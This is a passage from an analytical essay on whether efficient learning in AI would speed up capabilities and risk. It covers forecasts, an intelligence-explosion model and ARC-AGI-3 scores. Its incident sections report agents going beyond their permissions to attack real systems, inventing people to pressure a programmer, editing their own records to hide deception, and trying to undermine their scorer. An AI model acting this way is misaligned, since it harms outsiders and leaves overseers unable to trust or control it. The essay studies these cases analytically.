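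Patel has moved further than anyone else here. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, a June 2025 essay, he argued that the lack of continual learning was a huge bottleneck, because human employees are valuable mostly for what they learn in their first months, and a language model starts every session without that knowledge. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn on the job as easily as a person, for any white-collar work. He was growing more cautious about AI as Chollet's caution eased that year.

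He nevertheless accepted the implication. He expected AI's usefulness to jump sharply if someone solved continual learning, since copies in every kind of job could pool what they learned. His forecast was long but very uncertain, so although he thought superintelligence unlikely by 2028, he considered a misaligned one by then plausible enough to justify preparing for it.

In November 2026, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind about when superintelligence would arrive. Earlier that year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

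Patel's main reason fits poorly with an efficiency-based theory. He was moved largely by how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics, not by any solution to the bottleneck he had described in 2025. Mathematical answers can be checked exactly, so a system can become superhuman at mathematics through enormous amounts of practice. A model that learned AI research the same way could help invent continual learning without being capable of it. If that happens, dangerous skills will come before efficient learning, which reverses the order in the skeptical argument.

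Chollet and Patel both shortened their forecasts in the autumn of 2026, Chollet because of a test of learning and Patel mostly because of a record of performance. Their agreement is some reason to take the shorter forecasts seriously. It gives less support to the idea that learning efficiency was the measure to watch, since Patel might have changed his mind even if Astra had done badly at the games.

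### The answers compared

The table gives the date each person expressed their view, because several of these views are older than the results readers might expect them to address.

| | Would efficient learners gain capabilities fast? | Would that be dangerous? | Did the 2026 results change their view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Yes for broad new skills (2024), but he doubts an intelligence explosion (2017) | Only if people add goals and autonomy or misuse it (2024) | AGI forecast moved earlier; no statement found on danger |
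| Marcus | Leaves it open; the key question is how robust the new ability is (2026) | Concerned about new risks and weaker monitoring (2026) | Yes, he is less confident about both limits and risks |
| LeCun | Expects gradual progress (2024) | No, "zero concerns" about extinction (2026) | Not on extinction |
| Mitchell | Stresses how far machines are from human abstraction (2025) | Not an existential threat (2023) | Views given predate Astra |
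| Hernández-Orallo | Measures capability and generality separately, without forecasting speed (2020) | Depends also on how much control the system has (2020) | Views given predate Astra |
| Byrnes | Yes, possibly within months of the key discovery (2025) | Yes, by default (2025) | Views given predate Astra |
| Sutskever | Yes, though the speed is hard to predict (2025) | Yes, because of the power involved (2025) | Views given predate Astra |
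| Patel | Yes, especially if copies pool what they learn (2025) | Plausible enough to prepare for (2025) | Yes, he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, mainly because of mathematics |

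## Would efficient learning make capabilities grow fast?

Chollet now expects AI to match human learning within years, but he has argued since at least 2012 that this would not cause an intelligence explosion, in which each AI quickly builds a better one. Most of his reasons are also relevant to the more modest possibility that an efficient learner gains skills quickly without improving how it learns.

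### Intelligence and its surroundings

In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days, because the brain has built-in expectations about hands and a moving head. He added that children who grow up without human company never develop human intelligence. He concluded that improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as a factory doesn't produce more when only its conveyor belt speeds up. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance when results are averaged over every possible problem.

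Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long warned about AI, responded in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He pointed out that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without any regularities, while the real world is full of them. He used coin flips as an example. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for a coin with that bias and bad for most others. A rule that adjusts to the flips so far does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works for coins with any other bias. A person can also notice that the flips repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, which neither rule can do. None of these predictors works in every conceivable world, but some work in far more of the worlds we might actually be in.

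Yudkowsky granted that any learner needs some experience of a new situation, but said it need not be much. An AI might learn to control an octopus's body in three days rather than three decades. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go from scratch in three days and surpassed everything people knew about the game.

AlphaGo Zero is a poor example of efficient learning, though, because it played millions of games against itself. It learned quickly because a computer can play Go very fast without waiting for anything to happen in the outside world, and few skills can be practiced that way.

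Chollet has also argued that exceptionally intelligent people don't achieve more in proportion to their intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that people's brains are nearly the same in size, speed and design, so comparing people shows little about a machine that differs from all of them. Chimpanzees and people differ more, and only people have walked on the Moon.

Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree less than the title of Chollet's essay suggests. In *François Chollet*, a clip from the AI Podcast, Chollet agreed that people can accelerate any problem-solving process and that recursive self-improvement is real. He objected that once one part of a system speeds up, another part becomes the bottleneck. Yudkowsky expected bottlenecks too, but thought they would leave large gains. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster while their computers stayed the same, and guessed that research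 might go 50 times faster, even though the bottleneck would waste 95% of the improvement.

### Does science advance at a constant rate?

Chollet's other main argument is historical. The number of scientists grew about tenfold in 50 years during the twentieth century, and computers became about a million times faster after 1960. Yet in *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) judged that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. He thought the added resources had only made up for discoveries getting harder to make.

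He supported this with a small simulation of 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random difficulty between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one after another, and each used 100 points of effort on the remaining discoveries that added up to the most impact. On average, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

Chollet called this an exponential decline and concluded that an exponentially growing workforce produces only linear progress. His figures don't fit an exponential decline, in which each researcher would achieve the same fraction of the previous one's impact. The fraction here is 39% and then 79%. The running totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357 are much closer to a square-root rule, which would give 801, 1,133 and 1,387. The simulation's assumptions also lead to this rule until researchers have collected about two-thirds of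 the available impact.

Under a square-root rule, four times the effort gives twice the results. A field whose total effort doubled every ten years would therefore double its total results every twenty. Results would grow more slowly than effort, but still exponentially, until good discoveries ran out. But Chollet told readers to treat the model as "something you've read on a random blog".

He then applied the idea to an AI that rewrites itself. Each discovery helps the AI make the next one sooner but is worth less than the one before by a constant factor, so its total gains approach a ceiling. Chollet acknowledged that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remained. That early period could matter most for risk, since an AI needn't improve forever to get far ahead of people.

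Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress looks linear. He blamed badly run human institutions, and noted that every new scientist must learn from scratch, while software can copy what it knows. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but disputed this claim. He thought science had been accelerating because its results become tools for more science. For instance, quantum physics helped people build better computers, which physicists now use to run simulations.

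Neither side had a good measure of progress. Chollet rejected patent counts because they mostly reflect how many people work in a field, but his own comparison of two half-centuries of physics is only an impression. Even if he is right about the past, a tenfold increase over 50 years is less than 5% a year, and companies could add automated researchers much faster than that. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought expects that companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones soon after AI can do all of this research. Chollet's 2012 essay allows for faster than linear progress if resources grow fast enough.

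### How close people are to the limit

Another argument for slow growth is that learning efficiency has a maximum. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since a ball that is nearly round can be improved only marginally. By Towell's account, Chollet thinks people are already close to the limit and can get most of a machine's advantages in speed and memory from external tools.

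Chollet's definition does imply a limit, but only on intelligence in his sense. If a person needs 0.5 units of experience to learn a skill and a perfect learner needs 0.4, perfection saves just 20%. If the perfect learner also runs and receives experience 50 times as fast, it finishes in about one-sixtieth of the person's time. Nearly all of that gain comes from speed. The physicist David Deutsch saw nothing special about AI when billions of human minds already exist. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections and replies, similarly responds that speed, copying and coordination would be transformative by themselves.

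External tools give people only some of these advantages. Towell observes that a notebook can hold 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only a handful at once and will miss patterns that involve all of them. The limits of tools are even clearer with copying, since a company can copy a trained model in minutes but no tool lets a surgeon pass on 20 years of practice to a student overnight.

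People may not be so close to the limit anyway. Their early lead over machines on the ARC puzzles showed only that they learned better than the machines of the time, not how well anything could learn. Astra's lead over the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a typical successful player leaves considerable room for improvement, even if part of that lead comes from better planning.

### Waiting for experience

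Speed helps a learner much less when it has to wait for results from the real world. *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026) repeats an example from computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who note that AI may accelerate drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. In an invented example, if chemists need two years to find a drug and doctors need eight to test it, an AI that finds drugs 100 times faster cuts the total from ten years to just over eight.

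An efficient learner needs fewer trials than a merely fast one, which matters most when each trial takes a long time. If one learner masters a skill in 20 trials and another needs 500, one-minute trials would take them 20 minutes and about eight hours, a difference few people would care about. One-month trials would take them 20 months and almost 42 years. The less efficient learner's owner could catch up by running 25 trials at a time, but only if no trial depends on the results of the one before.

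Some evidence takes everyone the same amount of time to gather. If a drug harms one patient in a thousand, a test on ten patients will miss the harm 99% of the time, no matter who analyzes the results. Doctors and regulators would want a trial even if an AI had already guessed the outcome correctly.

### A model of AI research that improves itself

AI research doesn't need patients, and many of its experiments run entirely on computers, so it is the field where learning fast and gaining experience fast could most easily reinforce each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out the conditions under which this research would keep accelerating while computing hardware and human staff stay fixed. Economists call this kind of acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

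In the model, AI's contribution to research depends on its capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and its efficiency, which is the research output per unit of computing on tasks it already does. Ideas get harder to find over time, so research has to grow just to keep progress steady. An explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough to outweigh this.

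Gains in efficiency can't make up for missing capability, because researchers need every task done. If AI can write unlimited code but can't choose experiments, research still has to wait for people to choose them. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, unlimited AI labor on half the tasks would raise research output to at most about six times what the human staff could achieve alone. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times.

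Gains in capability can't make up for a lack of efficiency either. If a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power for its AI to do the work of another 1,000, teaching the AI more tasks only spreads that computing power over more work. The company still can't produce more than 2,000 researchers could. Since each idea is harder to find than the last, progress keeps slowing when the workforce stays the same size.

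Tadepalli reduces each condition to a ratio of growth rates, and an explosion occurs if both ratios exceed one:

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R}, \qquad r_C = \frac{k\, s\, g_h}{(1-\sigma)\, g_R}$$

The efficiency ratio is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In recent years, efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. In continuous growth rates these are 0.92 and 0.86, so the ratio is 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the minimum needed to sustain the next doubling was 2 times.

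The capability ratio starts from g_h, the growth rate of the time horizon. The time horizon is METR's measure of the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with 50% success, and it had been doubling every 131 days since 2023. The factor s is the share of that growth due to better software rather than more computing, which Tadepalli puts at 46%. The factor k converts longer tasks into a share of all research work, and its central value implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The last factor, σ, describes how easily more of one task can replace another. Together, these give a capability ratio of 3.45.

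Because all of these inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency ratio | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability ratio | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both ratios together | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. A more informative result is that efficiency was the lower ratio in 80% of the simulations. No explosions occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ about tenfold, so it is unclear which of these cases is closer to the truth.

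The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments use, which could slow research no matter how many automated researchers a company has. In the model, AI never takes over every research task, and an AI with better research judgment than any person counts only as a more efficient worker. The model's main estimate of efficiency ends in November 2025, before the AI models that mastered ARC-AGI-3.

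It also assumes that improvements feed back into research without delay. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the time each cycle of improvement takes shrinks rapidly toward zero. If training a new model always took three months, there could be only four generations a year. If each were three times as capable as the last, capabilities would grow 81-fold in a year, which is extremely fast but would still happen in separate steps that a government could track.

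### Two meanings of efficiency

Tadepalli's "efficiency" is a form of compute efficiency and is not directly related to learning from few examples. The 1.07 figure therefore does not measure how fast AI is getting better at learning, though readers of Chollet could easily think it does.

Learning from few examples would mostly affect the other half of the model, capability, where Tadepalli's central estimate is already well above the threshold. Many research tasks offer little practice, such as judging which of a laboratory's half-finished projects deserves more computing, and a system that could learn them from a few cases would be more capable. It would help with the tighter condition only if it also reduced the computing each task takes, which could happen if, for instance, a model solved in three attempts what used to take thirty. But Astra used fewer moves than people on ARC-AGI-3 and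 still cost about ten times as much.

A better learner might help more with the experiments that the model omits. If it could learn from ten training runs what other researchers learn from a hundred, the same computers would support ten times as many lines of research. Nobody has measured this effect at a leading AI company, but it is probably the most direct link between Chollet's kind of efficiency and faster AI research.

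The link could also run in the opposite direction, with faster AI progress leading to efficient learning. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a scenario in which AI first automates AI research and then, within months, develops a method that learns as efficiently as people do. In that case efficient learning would arrive after the acceleration had begun, too late to serve as a warning of it. Byrnes's sudden leap needs neither link, because in his account people find the better learning method themselves.

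### The dispute in the autumn of 2026

On September 28, 2026, more than 20 researchers warned that AI able to automate AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. They included Bengio, Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. They thought years of progress might take months or less. In some extrapolations, which they called tentative, AI would be completing months-long research projects by the middle of 2028.

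Part of the researchers' evidence came from inside Anthropic, where the share of research and development that AI did under only light human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The researchers also wrote that a single company might one day run an AI workforce equal to millions of top human researchers.

A day earlier, the futurist Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expected very rapid progress compared with other technologies, but he saw no sign of runaway acceleration and argued that even keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. He added that he might be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

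Tadepalli's estimate puts the loop almost exactly at the threshold, far from Naam's estimate. Some of the gap may be because Naam judges how strong the loop looks on current data, while Tadepalli calculates what would eventually happen if past rates of improvement continued. The Anthropic figures don't show which estimate is right, because they measure how much work AI does, and a company could hand a quarter of its research tasks to AI without making discoveries any sooner.

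In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative, but expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit its effects on society more than its capabilities do. This view doesn't depend on the strength of the loop, so someone could accept everything in the September warning about research speed and still agree with them about hospitals and courts. Their argument is much less reassuring about a system that acts mainly through computers, because such a system may not need any institution to adopt it.

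Narayanan has also challenged the inference that automating tasks makes research faster. In a September note on Anthropic's figures, he pointed to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release products only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify and leave them the hard-to-define work in between. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear, because adding agents to a problem brings more repetition.

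An efficient learner might pick up that work in between. A new employee learns it without a specification, by watching colleagues and making a few mistakes. If AI could do the same, Narayanan's bottleneck would shrink, so his prediction depends on AI remaining worse than people at this kind of learning. Astra's success at games that come without instructions is a small piece of evidence that AI may not remain worse, though office politics is much harder to interpret than a grid of colored cells.

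Forecasts still vary widely. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted in November that progress would soon be very rapid and that an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. Two days later, the economics writer Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubted that people should be arguing about explosions at all. Smith had already said in his introduction to Naam's essay that the AI of 2040 would look godlike whether or not an explosion happened.

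### Where fast gains would come first

Capabilities should grow fastest on tasks where a learner gets quick, clear results and its mistakes do little harm. Efficient learning changes which capabilities grow fastest, mainly by adding those for tasks that offer few examples.

| | Many examples | Few examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Results in seconds or minutes** | Mathematics and programming: fast gains even with inefficient learning | Unfamiliar software or one company's records: fast gains once learning is efficient |
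| **Results in months or years** | Predicting which loans will default: early gains from old records, then slower ones | Testing a new kind of drug: slow gains for any learner |

Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore poor evidence that AI has become an efficient learner. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. Editing gives quick results, but one podcast has a limited number of past episodes to learn from, and its owner's taste is hard to write down. If models began to learn jobs like that from a week of corrections, efficient learning would be the most natural explanation.

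Parts of AI research fall on each side of the table. Patel argues that AI research will gain early because it has many checkable measures of progress, including how well a model predicts unseen text and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also discusses Cindy Wu's objection that most of the work lies in defining measures that a system can't game. Small experiments produce results within minutes or hours, while a full training run can take months. An efficient learner would probably become good at small experiments first and improve more slowly at judging the largest training runs, because even a big company does only a few of those each year.

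## Is a fast learner dangerous if it has no goals of its own?

A system could learn AI research, or anything else, very quickly and still do nothing until someone gave it a task. For this reason, Chollet has argued that intelligence by itself is nearly harmless. His argument doesn't depend on AI learning badly, so Astra's scores can't refute it.

### Intelligence as a tool

In his 2024 interview with Carroll, Chollet argued at length that the ability to handle new situations doesn't give a system goals, calling it "just a pathfinding ability". A navigation app can find routes without having any desire to travel, and making it better at finding them wouldn't give it one.

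To threaten humanity, a machine would have to set goals without supervision, have values to base those goals on, and perceive and act without people in between. Intelligence provides none of these, so Chollet concluded that someone would have to engineer the danger deliberately. He thought a machine with all these features would start to be dangerous even before anyone made it intelligent. He accepted that people might misuse intelligence, which he compared to energy that can produce clean power or a bomb.

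Bengio, who is far more worried about AI, also thinks intelligence and goals can be separated. His *Introducing LawZero* describes a planned "Scientist AI" that would only estimate how probable a statement is, given other statements. It would take no actions and keep no memory. Developers could ask it whether another system's proposed action was likely to cause harm, and block the action if so.

But Bengio thinks people still have to invent a system without goals. According to Fortune (2026), he argues that developers train today's leading models to pursue objectives, such as being helpful, and that these models can develop hidden ones. Chollet expects an intelligent system to be a tool unless someone makes it something else, while Bengio expects that keeping it a tool will take work. A system with no memory also couldn't learn on the job, which is much of what companies want from an efficient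 learner.

### Built-in guardrails

LeCun would give machines objectives and rely on their content for safety. His July 2023 slides (LeCun, 2023) describe a system that uses a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions. A task objective measures how far each result is from the goal, and a guardrail objective, which the system can't change, measures whether the result is safe. The system then looks for the actions that score best on both objectives. Crest Africa quotes one guardrail he has suggested, "don't run people over".

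Suppose a delivery robot adds the two costs and counts each minute of travel as one point. The safe route takes ten minutes, and a shortcut through a crowd takes four. If the guardrail adds 100 points for endangering people, the shortcut totals 104 and the robot takes the safe route. If the designers set the penalty at 5, the shortcut totals 9 and the robot drives into the crowd. The guardrail is equally permanent in both cases, so the robot's safety depends on whether the designers chose the right penalty. The forum post *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* objects that LeCun doesn't specify what the guardrails are or how the system would learn to adjust them to each situation.

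Better learning could make such a system safer or more dangerous. The robot can avoid people only if it predicts where they will be, and a better learner would predict this more accurately. It would also be better at finding actions that satisfy the guardrail but defeat its purpose, such as driving so close behind people that they jump out of the way.

Language models don't use LeCun's design. In a talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he says AI should be safe by design, whereas developers try to make language models safe by fine-tuning, meaning extra training after the model has learned from text. A fine-tuned model's misbehavior therefore supports his criticism of fine-tuning but doesn't test his own design.

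### Agents with goals they were given

Chollet asked Carroll why anyone would want to give capable machines autonomous goals, and said it sounded like a bad idea. Companies have an obvious reason to grant some of that autonomy, since an agent that needs approval for every step saves little work. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a summary of a May 2026 report by METR, says that agents inside AI companies often have permissions comparable to employees'. METR knew of no company that strictly required people to oversee the agents. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their tasks, deceived their operators, or both.

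People still choose these agents' tasks and supply their electricity. But the agents act for hours without supervision and choose their own subgoals, the intermediate steps toward the task. Chollet's comparison with pathfinding suggests that subgoals are hard to avoid, because a system that finds its own long path has to choose places to reach along the way.

Geoffrey Hinton thinks AI could be dangerous without a malicious user, mainly because of the subgoals it might choose. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his example, in which someone asks an AI to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world. Hinton thinks greater intelligence might therefore make AI safer if its main concern were human well-being,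 but he says its main concern at present is to achieve whatever goal it is given.

### What happened in the 2026 incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Each model was attempting a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

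In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but continued in most reruns. In the fourth case, which Anthropic has studied less, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

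Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was that the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that their reasoning was biased toward that belief and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize a real system when shown the same evidence one piece at a time, without the work that came before.

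Anthropic found no goals in the models beyond the assigned task, and no attempts to hide evidence or work with other agents. This fits Chollet's view that machines don't acquire ambitions by becoming capable. People had told them to attack a target, switched off the usual safeguards and left the models connected to the internet.

Chollet's argument requires someone to engineer the danger deliberately, but nobody did so here. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the other version, partly because employees found it more usable. That ordinary product decision probably made the model more dangerous, and Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

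The motive is less clear in some of the year's other incidents. In July, agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent invented several people to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task.

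OpenAI's agents also attacked the AI company Hugging Face that month. METR found, as quoted by Platformer, that most of the agents involved wanted information about the program that scored their work so they could undermine it. They had apparently adopted a good score as a goal in itself. This is closer to a goal of their own than anything in Anthropic's four cases, though still very far from wanting to rule the world.

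### Would a better understanding have helped?

Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* that the incidents are evidence that AI isn't yet general. They say a truly general intelligence would reconsider its plan when events made the plan look absurd, and would question the instruction itself. If they are right, a system that learned about new situations as well as people do might behave better.

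AISI's experiments give some reason to doubt this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the attack on the programmer in a simulation. The researchers edited the model's summary of its work so far, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the programmer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every trial, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. The model could draw the right conclusion but often didn't act on it, and learning faster wouldn't obviously fix that.

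The same researchers gave eight models 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. Four of the others also have scores on the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, which allows a rough comparison between learning and behavior.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Runs with attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 8% |
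| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 32% |

OpenAI's better learner attacked more often than its predecessor, while Anthropic's attacked less often. Four models are too few to establish a pattern. The figures are also harder to interpret because Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and newer Anthropic models suspected they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that better learners are always worse behaved.

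When Opus 5 and Astra didn't carry out an attack, they mostly reasoned that it would be harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. A faster learner would presumably overcome more of those obstacles, which suggests that better learning adds most to the danger when a system is already willing to do the wrong thing.

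### What fast learning adds whatever the goals

Fast learning also shortens the time between the first sign of a skill and its mastery. In the earlier example, a poor learner needed 59 days to acquire a skill and a good one needed 5. An observer who detected the skill a fifth of the way through would have 47 days to respond to the poor learner and 4 to respond to the good one. This is only arithmetic, and it assumes both learners receive experience at the same rate.

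The evidence that experts can fall behind comes from new models arriving in quick succession, such as those behind the six-month jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk when testing earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as capabilities advanced. It is still conjecture that a single system already in use could go from novice to expert before anyone noticed.

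An efficient learner may also acquire skills that nobody tested for. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, and they did not reveal behavior this severe. This shows that tests have gaps, but Anthropic already knew the models could hack, and the surprise was mainly in how they used their skills. The incidents are therefore only indirect evidence about unexpected skills. The theory's prediction of open-ended gains is a stronger reason to expect such skills.

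Such a system could keep changing after release, so its safety tests would go out of date. Today's models change little in use, but they can already pass on some of what they discover. During AISI's tests, one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. The later agents gained these resources and instructions without any developer updating the model, though this is much less than gaining a lasting new skill.

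Larger changes are conjecture for now. If one explanation can fix a whole category of mistakes, as Chollet expects, a false explanation could do equally broad damage. A user who falsely told a hospital's AI that privacy rules didn't apply to research might change how it handled every patient's records. The hospital could also repair the damage with one good explanation, if someone noticed the problem and the system accepted the correction.

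A fast learner might reduce the expertise and data that malicious users need. Chollet told Carroll that he wanted every software developer to be able to adapt AI models to their own problems, and that anyone who could program in Python could easily do it on a recent laptop. The technical work is therefore already fairly easy, but suitable examples may be harder to get. For example, a criminal with only 20 examples of a dangerous technique could not teach it to a system that needed 500, but could teach it to one that needed 10.

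Those numbers are invented. The best related evidence is the experiment on mathematical text described earlier, which shows that developers can reduce the need for data. It doesn't show that criminals can do the same for dangerous skills, many of which also require equipment and practice.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can still block misuse, no matter how the model acquired the skill. When Anthropic applied the filters from its released models to three of its incidents, the filters flagged more than 40% of the steps in each, and a single flag is enough to end a session. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave these filters out.

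## Can learning efficiency be measured well enough to give warning?

If an AI system learns so fast that people have only a few days to respond to each new skill, they need to know how fast it learns before it starts. A measurement of learning speed is useful as a warning only if it changes before the danger arrives. It should rarely rise without any new danger (a false alarm) or stay low while danger grows (false comfort). It should also be hard for developers to manipulate and possible for people outside the company to check.

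ARC-AGI-3 is the most prominent measure of learning efficiency, and by December 2026 it had a record of about nine months.

### The record in 2026

The early scores were falsely reassuring. In May, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both still scored below 1% on the games, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Yet in mid-June, GPT-5.5 Pro ranked second out of 198 models on Epoch's index of general capability, ProPakistani reported. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the games. OpenAI pointed out that the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed.

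Hacking ability was also well ahead of the score. On July 8, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a spike in disclosed software flaws after Claude Mythos came out, and signs that AI was finding such flaws at scale. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month.

Skills gained through practice can do just as much damage as skills learned quickly, so anyone who took the low learning score as a sign of safety would have relaxed at the wrong time. The score may still have been correct, as a defender of the theory could argue, because the models had gained their skills through enormous amounts of practice.

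OpenAI's score in the standard harness then rose from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra in about two months. The table shows the best scores from any company alongside the records on Epoch's index.

| 2026 | Best ARC-AGI-3 score, standard harness | Record on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.5% | – |
| June | 1.5% | 161 |
| July | 30.2% | – |
| September | 62.7% | 169 |
| November | 81.2% | 174 |

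ARC-AGI-3 showed progress later than two other measures. Epoch AI found that its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length, so the index was climbing throughout the months when ARC-AGI-3 scores were close to zero. METR's time horizon for software tasks was also climbing during those months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and AXRP's *47* (2026) gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In November 2026 METR reported up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

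There is a modest case that the games gave an early sign of an above-trend rise in Epoch's index. Scores on the games jumped unusually in September, when Epoch judged Astra's index score of 169 to be within its existing trend. No such jump appeared in the index until November, when Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 beat the trend. Faisal adds that the ARC Prize team sees the same abilities, such as planning and exploration, behind the year's famous proofs. The Navier–Stokes proof came out in the same month as Astra, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came two months later.

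However, one jump followed by several impressive events is weak evidence of a leading signal. Another measure, OpenAI's pretraining loss, also moved earlier. It began falling faster in February, about seven months before Astra, but OpenAI didn't publish the figures until November.

It is also unclear how general the September jump was. When Astra launched, it did no better than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's index. A harder version has since replaced that one, and on it Astra scored six points above Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The earlier result is therefore weaker evidence that Astra had improved mainly at games.

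The Foundation claims a better record for its earlier tests. According to TBPN Digest (2026), its co-founder Mike Knoop argues that they reveal gaps in AI's abilities before those gaps matter economically. The first test supports this fairly well, since OpenAI's o3 did well on it in December 2024, about a year before coding agents became widely useful. The second test gave little warning, because models mastered it in late 2025, at about the same time as coding agents became widely useful. Knoop's claim therefore rests on one clear success, which the test's designers identified afterward.

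### Why the score jumped

The scoring rule, which squares the ratio of human to AI moves, explains part of the suddenness. *ARC-AGI-3* says that, to save money, testers stop a model on a level once it has used five times as many moves as the human baseline. A model that would need 50 times as many moves as a person therefore scores zero on that level, and so does a later, far more efficient model that would need six times as many.

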